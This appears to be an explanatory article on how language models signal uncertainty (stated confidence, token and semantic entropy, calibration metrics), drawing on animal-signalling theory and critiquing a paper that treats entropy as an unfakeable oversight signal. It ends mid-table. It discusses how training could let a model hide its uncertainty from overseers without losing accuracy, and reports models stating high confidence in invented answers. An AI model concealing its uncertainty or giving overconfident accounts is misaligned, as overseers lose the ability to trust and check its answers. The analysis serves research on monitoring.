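# Involuntary uncertainty signals in language models and whether training erases them

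## How language models express uncertainty and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. A user can ask the model how confident it is, and it will reply with a phrase such as "fairly confident" or a figure such as 85%. Researchers can also ignore that reply and measure how the model produced its answer, including how widely it spread its probabilities over the possible next words, how long it reasoned, how many seconds it took, and what the activity inside the network looked like. Comparing these measurements with the model's stated confidence requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and a more exact definition of uncertainty than the everyday one.

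### From text to an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary size. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and more than 100 in some large ones. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about money. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers.

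After its last layer, a language model turns the activations of the last token into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, which are the probabilities of the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

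Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would come up about once in twelve tries. Most systems sample, and they adjust the probabilities by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, though the original logits are the same. The variety of a model's answers therefore depends partly on a setting outside the network, and a measured spread of answers means little unless the temperature is known.

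The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each sampled token changes the text used for the next prediction, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers.

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they try approaches, check steps and sometimes start over. They produce the trace token by token, like any other text. Traces can be very long. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, can answer with or without a trace using the same weights, so researchers can study the effect of reasoning without changing the model.

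### How training shapes the probabilities

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Its penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.82 if the next word was "all", which had a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if it was "that", which had a probability of 0.08. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so pretraining directly rewards accurate probabilities. But these are probabilities of the next token, and the most likely continuation of a sentence can be a common misconception.

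Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same penalty on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. This turns a model that predicts web text into one that answers questions.

In learning from human preferences, people compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then use reinforcement learning or a related method to make the preferred kind of response more likely, often using a second model trained to predict the human choices. The raters judge the text they see, and no part of the procedure checks whether how certain the model sounds matches how often it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this stage and instruction tuning among the reasons models' stated confidence clusters near certainty.

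The most recent stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and assigns the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists a unit test for code and an exact match with a known answer as typical checkers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR. The model samples a group of responses to one problem, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are correct and get 1 while the rest get 0, the correct ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the two correct responses more probable and the other six less so. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation, and Ma and colleagues found that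 models trained this way grow more confident in their wrong answers too.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

People who call a model "uncertain" may mean that its answer is likely to be wrong. A single answer is either right or wrong, so this chance of error is meaningful only for a group of similar answers, as the share of answers with a given sign of doubt that are false.

Researchers may instead call a model uncertain when it would answer differently if asked again. They measure this by sampling the same question repeatedly and computing the answer entropy, which is the spread of the final answers. If they first group answers that mean the same thing, they call the measure semantic entropy. Using spread to estimate the chance of error goes back at least to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). That paper reported that agreement among samples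 correlated highly with accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, and it proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

Or they may mean a state inside the network that affects what the model does next, such as whether it answers, declines or looks something up.

Suppose a user asks a model fifteen times for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" every time. Judged by error, the model should doubt its answer, but the spread across its replies is zero. The replies also don't show whether the network has some internal doubt that would lead it to decline to answer if it had that option.

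*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Checking whether a model repeats its answer therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models. Self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

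Reasoning also seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, eight times per problem on five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model. The model was also wrong less often with reasoning on, so agreement among its answers was still some evidence that they were correct.

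The best evidence that a model's internal confidence is distinct from its chance of error comes from an experiment that changed the internal state directly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They averaged the activations from 25 trials in which the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining and subtracted the average from 25 trials in which it barely did. They then added the resulting vector, or its reverse, to the activations while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The intervention made the model far more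 willing to answer without making its answers more accurate, as one would expect if the state that governs behavior is distinct from the chance of error it normally tracks.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most studies compare an uncertainty signal with the model's chance of error, because whether an answer is wrong can be checked. They judge the signal by two standards, and it can meet either one without meeting the other.

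Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of answers in it:

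ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

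Take six answers, four right and two wrong, and three signals that assign them a confidence in percent.

| Answer | Result | Two-level signal | Overconfident signal | Constant signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90 | 99 | 66.7 |
| 2 | right | 90 | 98 | 66.7 |
| 3 | right | 90 | 97 | 66.7 |
| 4 | right | 50 | 96 | 66.7 |
| 5 | wrong | 50 | 95 | 66.7 |
| 6 | wrong | 50 | 94 | 66.7 |
| **ECE** | | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0 |
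| **AUROC** | | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two-level signal sorts the answers into two bins. In the 90% bin, all three answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. In the 50% bin, one of three is right, so the gap is 0.17. Each bin holds half the answers, which gives an ECE of 0.13. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, making eight pairs. The signal ranks the right answer higher in six pairs and ties in two. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 7/8.

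The overconfident signal never drops below 94% although a third of the answers are wrong, and its ECE is more than twice as large. But it scores every right answer above every wrong one, so a user who learned to distrust anything at or below 95% would catch both errors. The constant signal is perfectly calibrated because it is always two thirds, the same as the share of right answers, but a user can't use it to decide which answers to check. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) prefer AUROC for this reason. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, they give the example of a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and reports 70% confidence on all of them.

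Ranking also deserves more attention than calibration because someone who has a few hundred answers with known results can correct bad calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores. Kumaran and colleagues divided the logits of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 4.1, a value fitted on 1,000 separate questions, and reached an ECE of 0.046 with an AUROC of 0.90. Rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order cannot improve a poor AUROC.

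An AUROC below 0.5 means that a signal tends to rank wrong answers as more certain than right ones. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy, tested on science questions answered by Llama 3.1-8B, scored 0.88 when the wrong answers varied across samples but 0.46 when the errors were self-consistent, meaning that the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A single score for the whole benchmark would have combined these two results.

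A high AUROC does not guarantee better decisions. AUROC is usually calculated over answers to many questions, so a signal can score well by identifying the hard questions, even if it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes among sampled answers by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote.

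### Verbalized confidence and the signals compared with it

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. Eliciting it takes almost no extra computation and doesn't require access to the model's internals. Devic and colleagues use it as the baseline for their own signal. They ask for it in three ways: as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, and as part of a list of five candidate answers.

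Current models tend to overstate their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks, but that models are underconfident on the easiest tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

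A more basic doubt is whether the stated number measures anything stable. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models the same questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlations between formats lay between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Under the scoring in the third format, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that acted on a confidence of 90% would always answer. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but chose to pass in 26.8% of those.

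In the same study, verbalized confidence behaved much like the constant signal. On 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, it had an ECE of 0.037 after rescaling, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, as measured by how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may be steadier across formats. But stated confidence is text, so any stage of training that shapes a model's text can also affect the confidence it states.

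Four other signals do not depend on the model's statements about itself. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Trace length is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. Response time is the delay, in seconds, between the question and the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the answer is correct, from the model's activations.

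## What makes a signal involuntary

An involuntary signal is a measurable by-product of producing an answer. It carries information about uncertainty without being a statement about it. Examples are token entropy, trace length, response time and probe readouts. "Involuntary" describes how the signal arises and doesn't imply that a model has a will. Such a signal isn't necessarily honest, since a by-product can mislead and training can change it. Biologists and economists have long studied what keeps a signal honest when the sender would gain by deceiving, and several of their distinctions also apply to language models.

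### Cues, signals and indices

In *Animal Signals*, Maynard-Smith and Harper (2003) treat reliability as the central problem in the study of signals. They observe that most animal signals are reliable, because receivers would otherwise ignore them. According to *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals*, he counted a trait as a signal only if it changed another organism's behavior to the sender's benefit, had evolved for that purpose, and worked because the receiver had evolved to respond to it.

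A cue carries information without having evolved to do so. A mosquito can find a sleeping person by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but people don't exhale to attract mosquitoes. An involuntary signal starts out as a cue in this sense, because developers don't train a network to spread its probabilities so that someone can read doubt from them. It stays a cue only as long as nothing selects it for its effect on the reader. If developers began rewarding low entropy because users trust low-entropy answers, entropy would become a signal in Maynard Smith's sense and could deceive as any other signal can.

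An index is a signal that a sender cannot fake, because some constraint ties it to the quality it shows. The calls of toads and stags indicate body size, and biologists assume that anatomy prevents a small animal from sounding like a large one. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, recommend calling such a trait a "putative" index until someone demonstrates the constraint. A correlation does not demonstrate it, since a call could match body size in every animal measured even if small animals could fake it when they had a reason to. Likewise, a high AUROC shows that a model's entropy tracked its errors in one test, but not that any constraint ties the two together.

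### Costly signals and cheap talk

A sender may be able to fake a signal but lose by doing so. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, distinguish this kind of signal, called a costly signal, from an index, which is impossible to fake. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is honest because it is a handicap that only a strong male can survive carrying. Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model persuaded most biologists that Zahavi was right.

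Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea, that displays stay honest because the same increase in display harms weak males more than strong ones. They call the model virtually identical to one that the economist Michael Spence had built for the job market. Suppose a diploma raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000, and earning it costs an able student $60,000 in effort and a weak student $140,000. The able student gains $40,000 and the weak student would lose $40,000, so only able students earn diplomas, and employers can trust a diploma as a sign of ability. If the able student's cost fell to $5,000, the diploma would be just as trustworthy. A signal can therefore stay honest even when honest senders lose almost nothing by sending it, as long as cheaters would lose more than they gain.

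A model by the biologist Magnus Enquist, which Penn and Számadó also describe, is an extreme case of this because animals lose nothing by the act of signaling itself. Two animals want the same resource, and each first signals either "weak" or "strong". A weak animal that signals "strong" scares off other weak animals but ends up fighting strong ones. As long as it loses more in those fights than it gains by bluffing, the signals are honest.

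Without such a penalty, a free message is cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows a value and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In their model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the value falls in. In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

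A simple example shows how much information can be lost when an adviser and a client want different things. The adviser knows the chance that a claim is true, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. The adviser wants the client to act as if the chance were 10 points higher than it is. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the client's action and that party's ideal. Exact figures are worthless because the adviser would inflate them and the client would know it. At best, the adviser can send one of two messages, "below 30%" or "above 30%", and the client acts as if the chance were 15% or 65%, respectively. An adviser who knows the chance is exactly 30% wants the client to act on 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so neither message is better for the adviser. If the adviser's bias reaches 25 points, no message carries any information.

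Verbalized confidence resembles cheap talk, except that the incentive to exaggerate comes from training rather than from an adviser's preferences, since raters can reward an answer for sounding sure. In Crawford and Sobel's model, cheap talk can still be quite informative when the adviser has little to gain from exaggerating.

### Hesitation before an answer

The same problem arises when a person pauses before replying. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) describes an experiment, published by Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark in 1993, in which 25 students each answered 40 questions, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. On average, their answers began 2.23 seconds after the question ended when they said neither "uh" nor "um", 2.65 seconds after when they said "uh", and 8.83 seconds after when they said "um".

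Listeners use the delay before a reply to judge whether a speaker knows the answer. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) edited recorded replies so that each came after either one second or five. Listeners thought a speaker who answered after five seconds was less likely to know the answer than one who answered after one. When the reply was a non-answer, such as "I don't know", the longer delay made them think the speaker was more likely to know. The listeners had no way to tell that an editor had produced the delay.

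Psychologists have disagreed about whether "uh" and "um" are symptoms of trouble in speaking or words that speakers choose. Clark and Fox Tree argue that they are words, and their best evidence is that speakers can leave them out. They cite recorded inaugural addresses by US presidents from 1940 to 1996, which contain no "uh" or "um", though presidents usually read those speeches from a text. A comparison of lecturers at Columbia University is stronger evidence. The formal setting of a lecture reduced their fillers to 3.23 a minute, from 5.18 in interviews, even though they paused more when lecturing.

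A silent pause is harder to control than a filler because a speaker can't give an answer before she has found it. She can still lengthen the pause by choice, so a slow answer may come from difficulty, politeness or acting, but a quick correct answer is good evidence that she knew it.

### Three questions for any signal

These cases suggest three questions to ask of any signal. The first is what causes it. An index is trustworthy because of its cause, and Brennan and Williams's listeners went wrong because they mistook the cause of the delay. The second is whether training has acted on it, because selection turns a cue into a signal, as public speaking courses do with "um". The third is how much changing it would reduce accuracy. A language model has no survival to risk, but when training rewards correct answers, a change that makes its answers worse also reduces its reward.

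| Signal | What causes it | Has training acted on it? | What would changing it cost in accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The network writes it as text, usually after the answer | Yes, at any stage that shapes text | Nothing, if the answer comes first |
| Token entropy | The gaps between the logits | Yes: pretraining fits the probabilities directly, and reinforcement learning shifts them | Possibly nothing, if the top token stays the same |
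| Trace length | Difficulty, but also habits such as rechecking | Yes, through rewards for correct answers and sometimes through penalties on length | Little for padding; possibly a lot for cutting steps on hard problems |
| Response time | The number of tokens, the hardware and the load on the server | Only through the number of tokens | Nothing, if the server adds the delay |
| Probe readout | Activations, which a separately trained classifier interprets | Training changes the activations but rarely rewards the readout | Unknown; it depends on whether the network uses the same activations to answer |

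Stated confidence does worst on all three questions, but no constraint has been proven for any of the other signals either. Response time resembles human hesitation the least, despite its name, because a busy server can delay an easy answer. Probe readouts may be the hardest to alter, but a probe fitted to past data can give wrong readings even if the network still holds the information.

### The argument that entropy cannot be faked

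Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make the most explicit case for treating token entropy as an index. They begin with stated confidence, which in their tests on four families of models had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. The models reported the highest confidence when they were making things up. Mason and Anand conclude that an overseer who sees only text is watching a channel that training fully controls. They propose exporting entropy along with the text, and their argument for trusting it runs as follows:

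1. The network produces entropy and the answer in the same computation.
2. Standard training does not adjust entropy separately from the answer.
3. Therefore a model cannot fake low entropy without changing what it computes, which would make its answers less accurate.

Mason and Anand wrote 200 questions to test the signal. Half had known answers, including 20 whose answers are true but sound implausible, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other half had no correct answer. Of these, 25 were about invented people and papers, 25 about invented historical events, 25 about future or private facts, and 25 about invented citations. Four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered all of them, giving 800 responses. Entropy separated the two halves with a pooled AUROC of 0.757. Response length alone reached 0.63, and no combination of text features passed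 0.70. Mason and Anand also tested five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. For these models they could see only the five most probable tokens at each step, and the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

These scores measure how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones. A model can get a known fact wrong, and it can correctly decline to answer a question about an invented treaty. Entropy also ranked the questions similarly across the four original models, with an average rank correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand take this as a sign that the signal generalizes. But if four different networks agree that closely, their entropy may depend more on the kind of question, such as whether it contains an unfamiliar name, than on what each network knows.

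The paper is also inconsistent about whether invented answers have higher or lower entropy than true ones. One passage and a plot of the entropy distributions indicate that it is lower, but a set of example traces shows the reverse. An overseer needs to know whether to check high-entropy or low-entropy responses, and the answer may differ between types of response. Mason and Anand point out that models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy, so by this measure an honest refusal looks like a confidently stated fact.

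Mason and Anand report that invented citations have lower entropy than real ones, because a model that has learned the format can fluently produce an author, a year and a plausible title, while a real reference requires particular details that may be rare in its training data. A check that flags high entropy would therefore pick out the real references instead of the invented ones. Mason and Anand give no separate AUROC for this reversal, and their 200 questions have no category for real references, so the size of the effect is unclear. They suggest looking citations up in a database, and accept that entropy measures how confidently a model generates text and that a model can generate false text confidently.

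### Two impossibility theorems

Mason and Anand also offer two theorems about the limits of text. The first concerns a model whose response depends only on the question. Their example is a request for the findings of a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto on mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its findings. In world B there is no such study, and an honest model abstains. They call a model honest with margin ε if it gives the right response with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Honesty in both worlds would then require

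P(correct answer | question) ≥ 1 − ε and P(abstain | question) ≥ 1 − ε.

The model receives the same question in both worlds, so the same probabilities must satisfy both conditions. The two responses are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. But the conditions require a total of at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. With ε = 0.1, for example, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time.

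The second theorem concerns whether a model can learn to behave differently in the two worlds when it has access to documents that make this possible in principle. A supervisor rewards the model's responses but can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking a plausible invention would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees the same question and the same response in both worlds, and gives the same reward. According to Mason and Anand, training then makes the same update in both, so the model never learns to answer in one and abstain in the other. A lemma extends the result to chains of judges in which each judge sees only what the previous one passed on.

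The first proof is sound but has little bearing on actual training. The second depends on the assumption that what the supervisor sees determines the update. In a real network, the update also depends on the model's input, which contains different documents in the two worlds. A model could also learn to abstain on questions the supervisor can check and carry the habit over to questions the supervisor can't check. Mason and Anand verified their theorems with the proof checker Lean, but for the second theorem the verified part shows only that the updates are equal, given the assumption about the supervisor. They argue only informally that equal updates mean the model cannot become honest.

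Exporting entropy does not escape the first theorem, although Mason and Anand write that it "escapes the impossibility". Entropy depends on the question, the weights and the tokens already written. If the weights and the question are the same in both worlds, the entropy of the model's response to the Yamamoto question is the same too, so it can't be used to tell which world the model is in. A model trained in world A would have read about the study and would therefore have different weights, but those weights could also produce a different answer, so the theorem would no longer constrain the text either. Mason and Anand's own remedy for the first theorem is to give the model information about the world, such as retrieved documents, which does not involve entropy.

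Entropy poses a stronger challenge to the second theorem. If it differs between a grounded answer and an invented one, the supervisor no longer sees the same thing in both worlds, and the proof fails. This challenge works only where entropy differs in a consistent direction. A supervisor who used entropy to set rewards would also be training the model on it, so entropy would no longer be just a by-product.

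### Testing the premises

Entropy and the answer come from the same computation, since both depend on the logits. But under greedy decoding, the answer depends only on which logit is largest, while entropy depends on the gaps between all the logits. For a set of probabilities *p*, entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

If three possible tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is about 0.83 nats. Doubling the logits changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and cuts the entropy to about 0.44 nats. The top token is the same, so greedy decoding gives the same answer with little more than half the apparent uncertainty. An overseer who checks only answers above 0.6 nats would no longer check this one.

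Uniform rescaling distorts the ranking of questions less. Suppose a harder question has logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, with an entropy of 1.02 nats. Doubling these logits too lowers the entropy to 0.83, which is still higher than the easier question's 0.44. With more varied sets of logits, rescaling can reverse the order of some pairs of questions, but most keep their order. The AUROC would therefore change little, and an overseer could reset the threshold, as with any badly calibrated signal.

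The ranking can disappear if the scaling varies from question to question. For example, multiplying the easier question's logits by 2 and the harder one's by 4 turns both sets into 4, 2 and 0. Their entropies are then identical, but neither greedy answer has changed. In principle, then, a model could lose the signal completely without becoming less accurate. Whether a model ever does so depends on what its training rewards.

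Pretraining penalizes unjustified confidence on every token. If the next token really followed the frequencies 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the average penalty would be 0.83 with the original logits and 0.99 with the doubled ones. Entropy carries information after pretraining because pretraining acts directly on the probabilities, which supports Mason and Anand's conclusion but undermines their premise.

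Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no such penalty. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.67 or 0.87, and a model that puts more probability on correct answers samples them more often and so gets more reward. Sharpening can therefore increase reward, and Ma and colleagues' finding that such training also makes models more confident in their wrong answers suggests that it sharpens those too. Mason and Anand measured only finished models, with no comparisons before and after a stage of training, so their experiment cannot show whether training preserves the link between entropy and error.

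Mason and Anand's own results also count against the conclusion that a model cannot fake low entropy without losing accuracy. They argue that a model cannot learn to combine low entropy with wrong tokens, because confidence and token probability come from one computation. Yet an invented citation is a sequence of wrong tokens with low entropy, and they list confident hallucinations among the signal's known failures. They establish a correlation in models that nobody had trained to hide their uncertainty, which makes entropy a putative index by Penn and Számadó's standard. They limit their claim to standard training and did not test whether adversarial fine-tuning that rewards confident probabilities on invented content could break the link, a possibility they leave open.

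## Token probability and entropy as signals

A model's output probabilities can signal uncertainty about a single token, a whole reply, or the answer that the reply expresses. Researchers use "entropy" and "confidence" for all three, but the measures can give different results for the same reply, and a reasoning trace can make one of them useless while barely affecting another.

### Three measures on one example

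Token entropy is −Σ p ln p over the probabilities of the next token. Researchers usually average it over the tokens of a reply.

Sequence probability is the probability of one exact reply. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(reply) = p(first token) × p(second token | first) × p(third token | first two) × …

Answer entropy applies the entropy formula to final answers instead of tokens. If P(a) is the total probability of all the replies that give answer a,

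answer entropy = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

Nobody can list every reply a real model might give, so researchers estimate P(a) from repeated samples.

A toy model is small enough that all three can be calculated exactly. When asked for the capital of Australia, it starts its reply with "Canberra" (probability 0.5), "It's" (0.4) or "Sydney" (0.1). After "It's", it continues with "Canberra" (0.9) or "Sydney" (0.1). The reply always ends after the city's name.

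| Reply | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| It's Canberra | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | (0.94 + 0.33) ÷ 2 = 0.63 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| It's Sydney | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.63 |

The model names Canberra with a total probability of 0.86 and Sydney with 0.14, so its answer entropy is 0.40 nats. Counting the four wordings as four different answers would give 1.07 nats, but more than half of that comes from whether the model says "It's", which doesn't reflect uncertainty about the city. Token entropy also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer. It is high at the first token mainly because the model could start its sentence in two ways, and it is lower for the wrong reply "It's Sydney" than for the right reply "Canberra".

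Sequence probability falls with every added token, so "It's Canberra" scores 0.36 and "Canberra" scores 0.50, although both make the same claim. A common correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. This raises "It's Canberra" to 0.60 and leaves "Canberra" at 0.50, which reverses their order. With either method, both replies score well below the total probability of 0.86 that the model gives to Canberra.

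A model can also have low entropy when it is wrong. Suppose a second model starts its answer with "Sydney" with a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra" with 0.03. Its token entropy and answer entropy are both 0.13 nats, so by either measure it is much more certain than the first model, which is usually right. Both entropies are calculated only from the model's own probabilities, so they can track correctness only if training has tied those probabilities to correctness.

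Some models show almost no token entropy. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gave small models yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and found a mean token entropy near zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. Tiny differences in entropy could still rank the answers in principle, but they make it hard to set a threshold.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the part of the spread that comes from wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculated it in three steps:

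1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and take the entropy.

When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, discrete semantic entropy uses each group's share of the samples instead. With ten samples, this measure is coarse. If the toy model named Canberra nine times out of ten, the entropy would be 0.33 nats, and if it did so eight times, 0.50. All ten samples would name Canberra in about 22% of attempts, giving an entropy of zero.

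Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name G12D on the next. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

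The grouping step can go wrong. When Llama 2 dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1 October 1998" and sometimes to "1998", the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. Long replies are also a problem, because a model that rewrites a biography may mention the same facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

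Those models are now several generations old, but semantic entropy is still a standard baseline. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), it had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84 for Gemma-7B's answers on five datasets, and the discrete version did about equally well. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of entropy over exact wordings on biomedical questions, but less than 0.01 higher on arithmetic word problems, perhaps because there are few ways to reword a number. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy was among the most consistently strong methods for models that take audio as input, though the ranking of methods was less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

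Semantic entropy is no longer clearly the best measure. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on five models and found that two other measures of agreement among samples (Deg and EigV) did best overall. They also found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores on every method they could compare, so a threshold chosen for a small model would flag too few answers from a large one. Measuring agreement among samples takes a lot of computation. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy required about 6 times as much computation as average token entropy with five samples and 11 times as much with ten. But sampling-based semantic methods ranked long answers about images much better than token-level methods did.

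### When falling entropy means progress

Researchers can also measure uncertainty while a model is still reasoning. They cut the reasoning trace off, let the model finish from there many times, and measure the spread of the final answers. The spread usually narrows as the trace goes on, but it can narrow around the wrong answer. For example, if a step lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises that of a wrong one from 0.5 to 0.9, answer entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

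Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state what has to hold for entropy to be a useful guide here. Let δ be the fall in answer entropy that a reasoning step produces, and let Δ be the logarithm of the right answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The assumption is that

E[Δ | δ > 0] ≥ ε > 0

Under this assumption, steps that make the model more certain also make the right answer more probable on average. Individual steps may still make the right answer less probable. In the example above, Δ is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or −1.61. The assumption would fail if such steps were typical.

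Testing this at every step would take too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used a substitute. They took one trace per question, cut it at regular intervals and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They then calculated the correlation, along the trace, between answer entropy and the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. A correlation near 1 means that the answers converge on the truth, and a negative one means that they tend to converge on something else. They ran sixteen models on four sets of problems. Four of the model families show the pattern:

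| Model | Version | Grade-school math | Competition algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | base | −0.53 | −0.56 |
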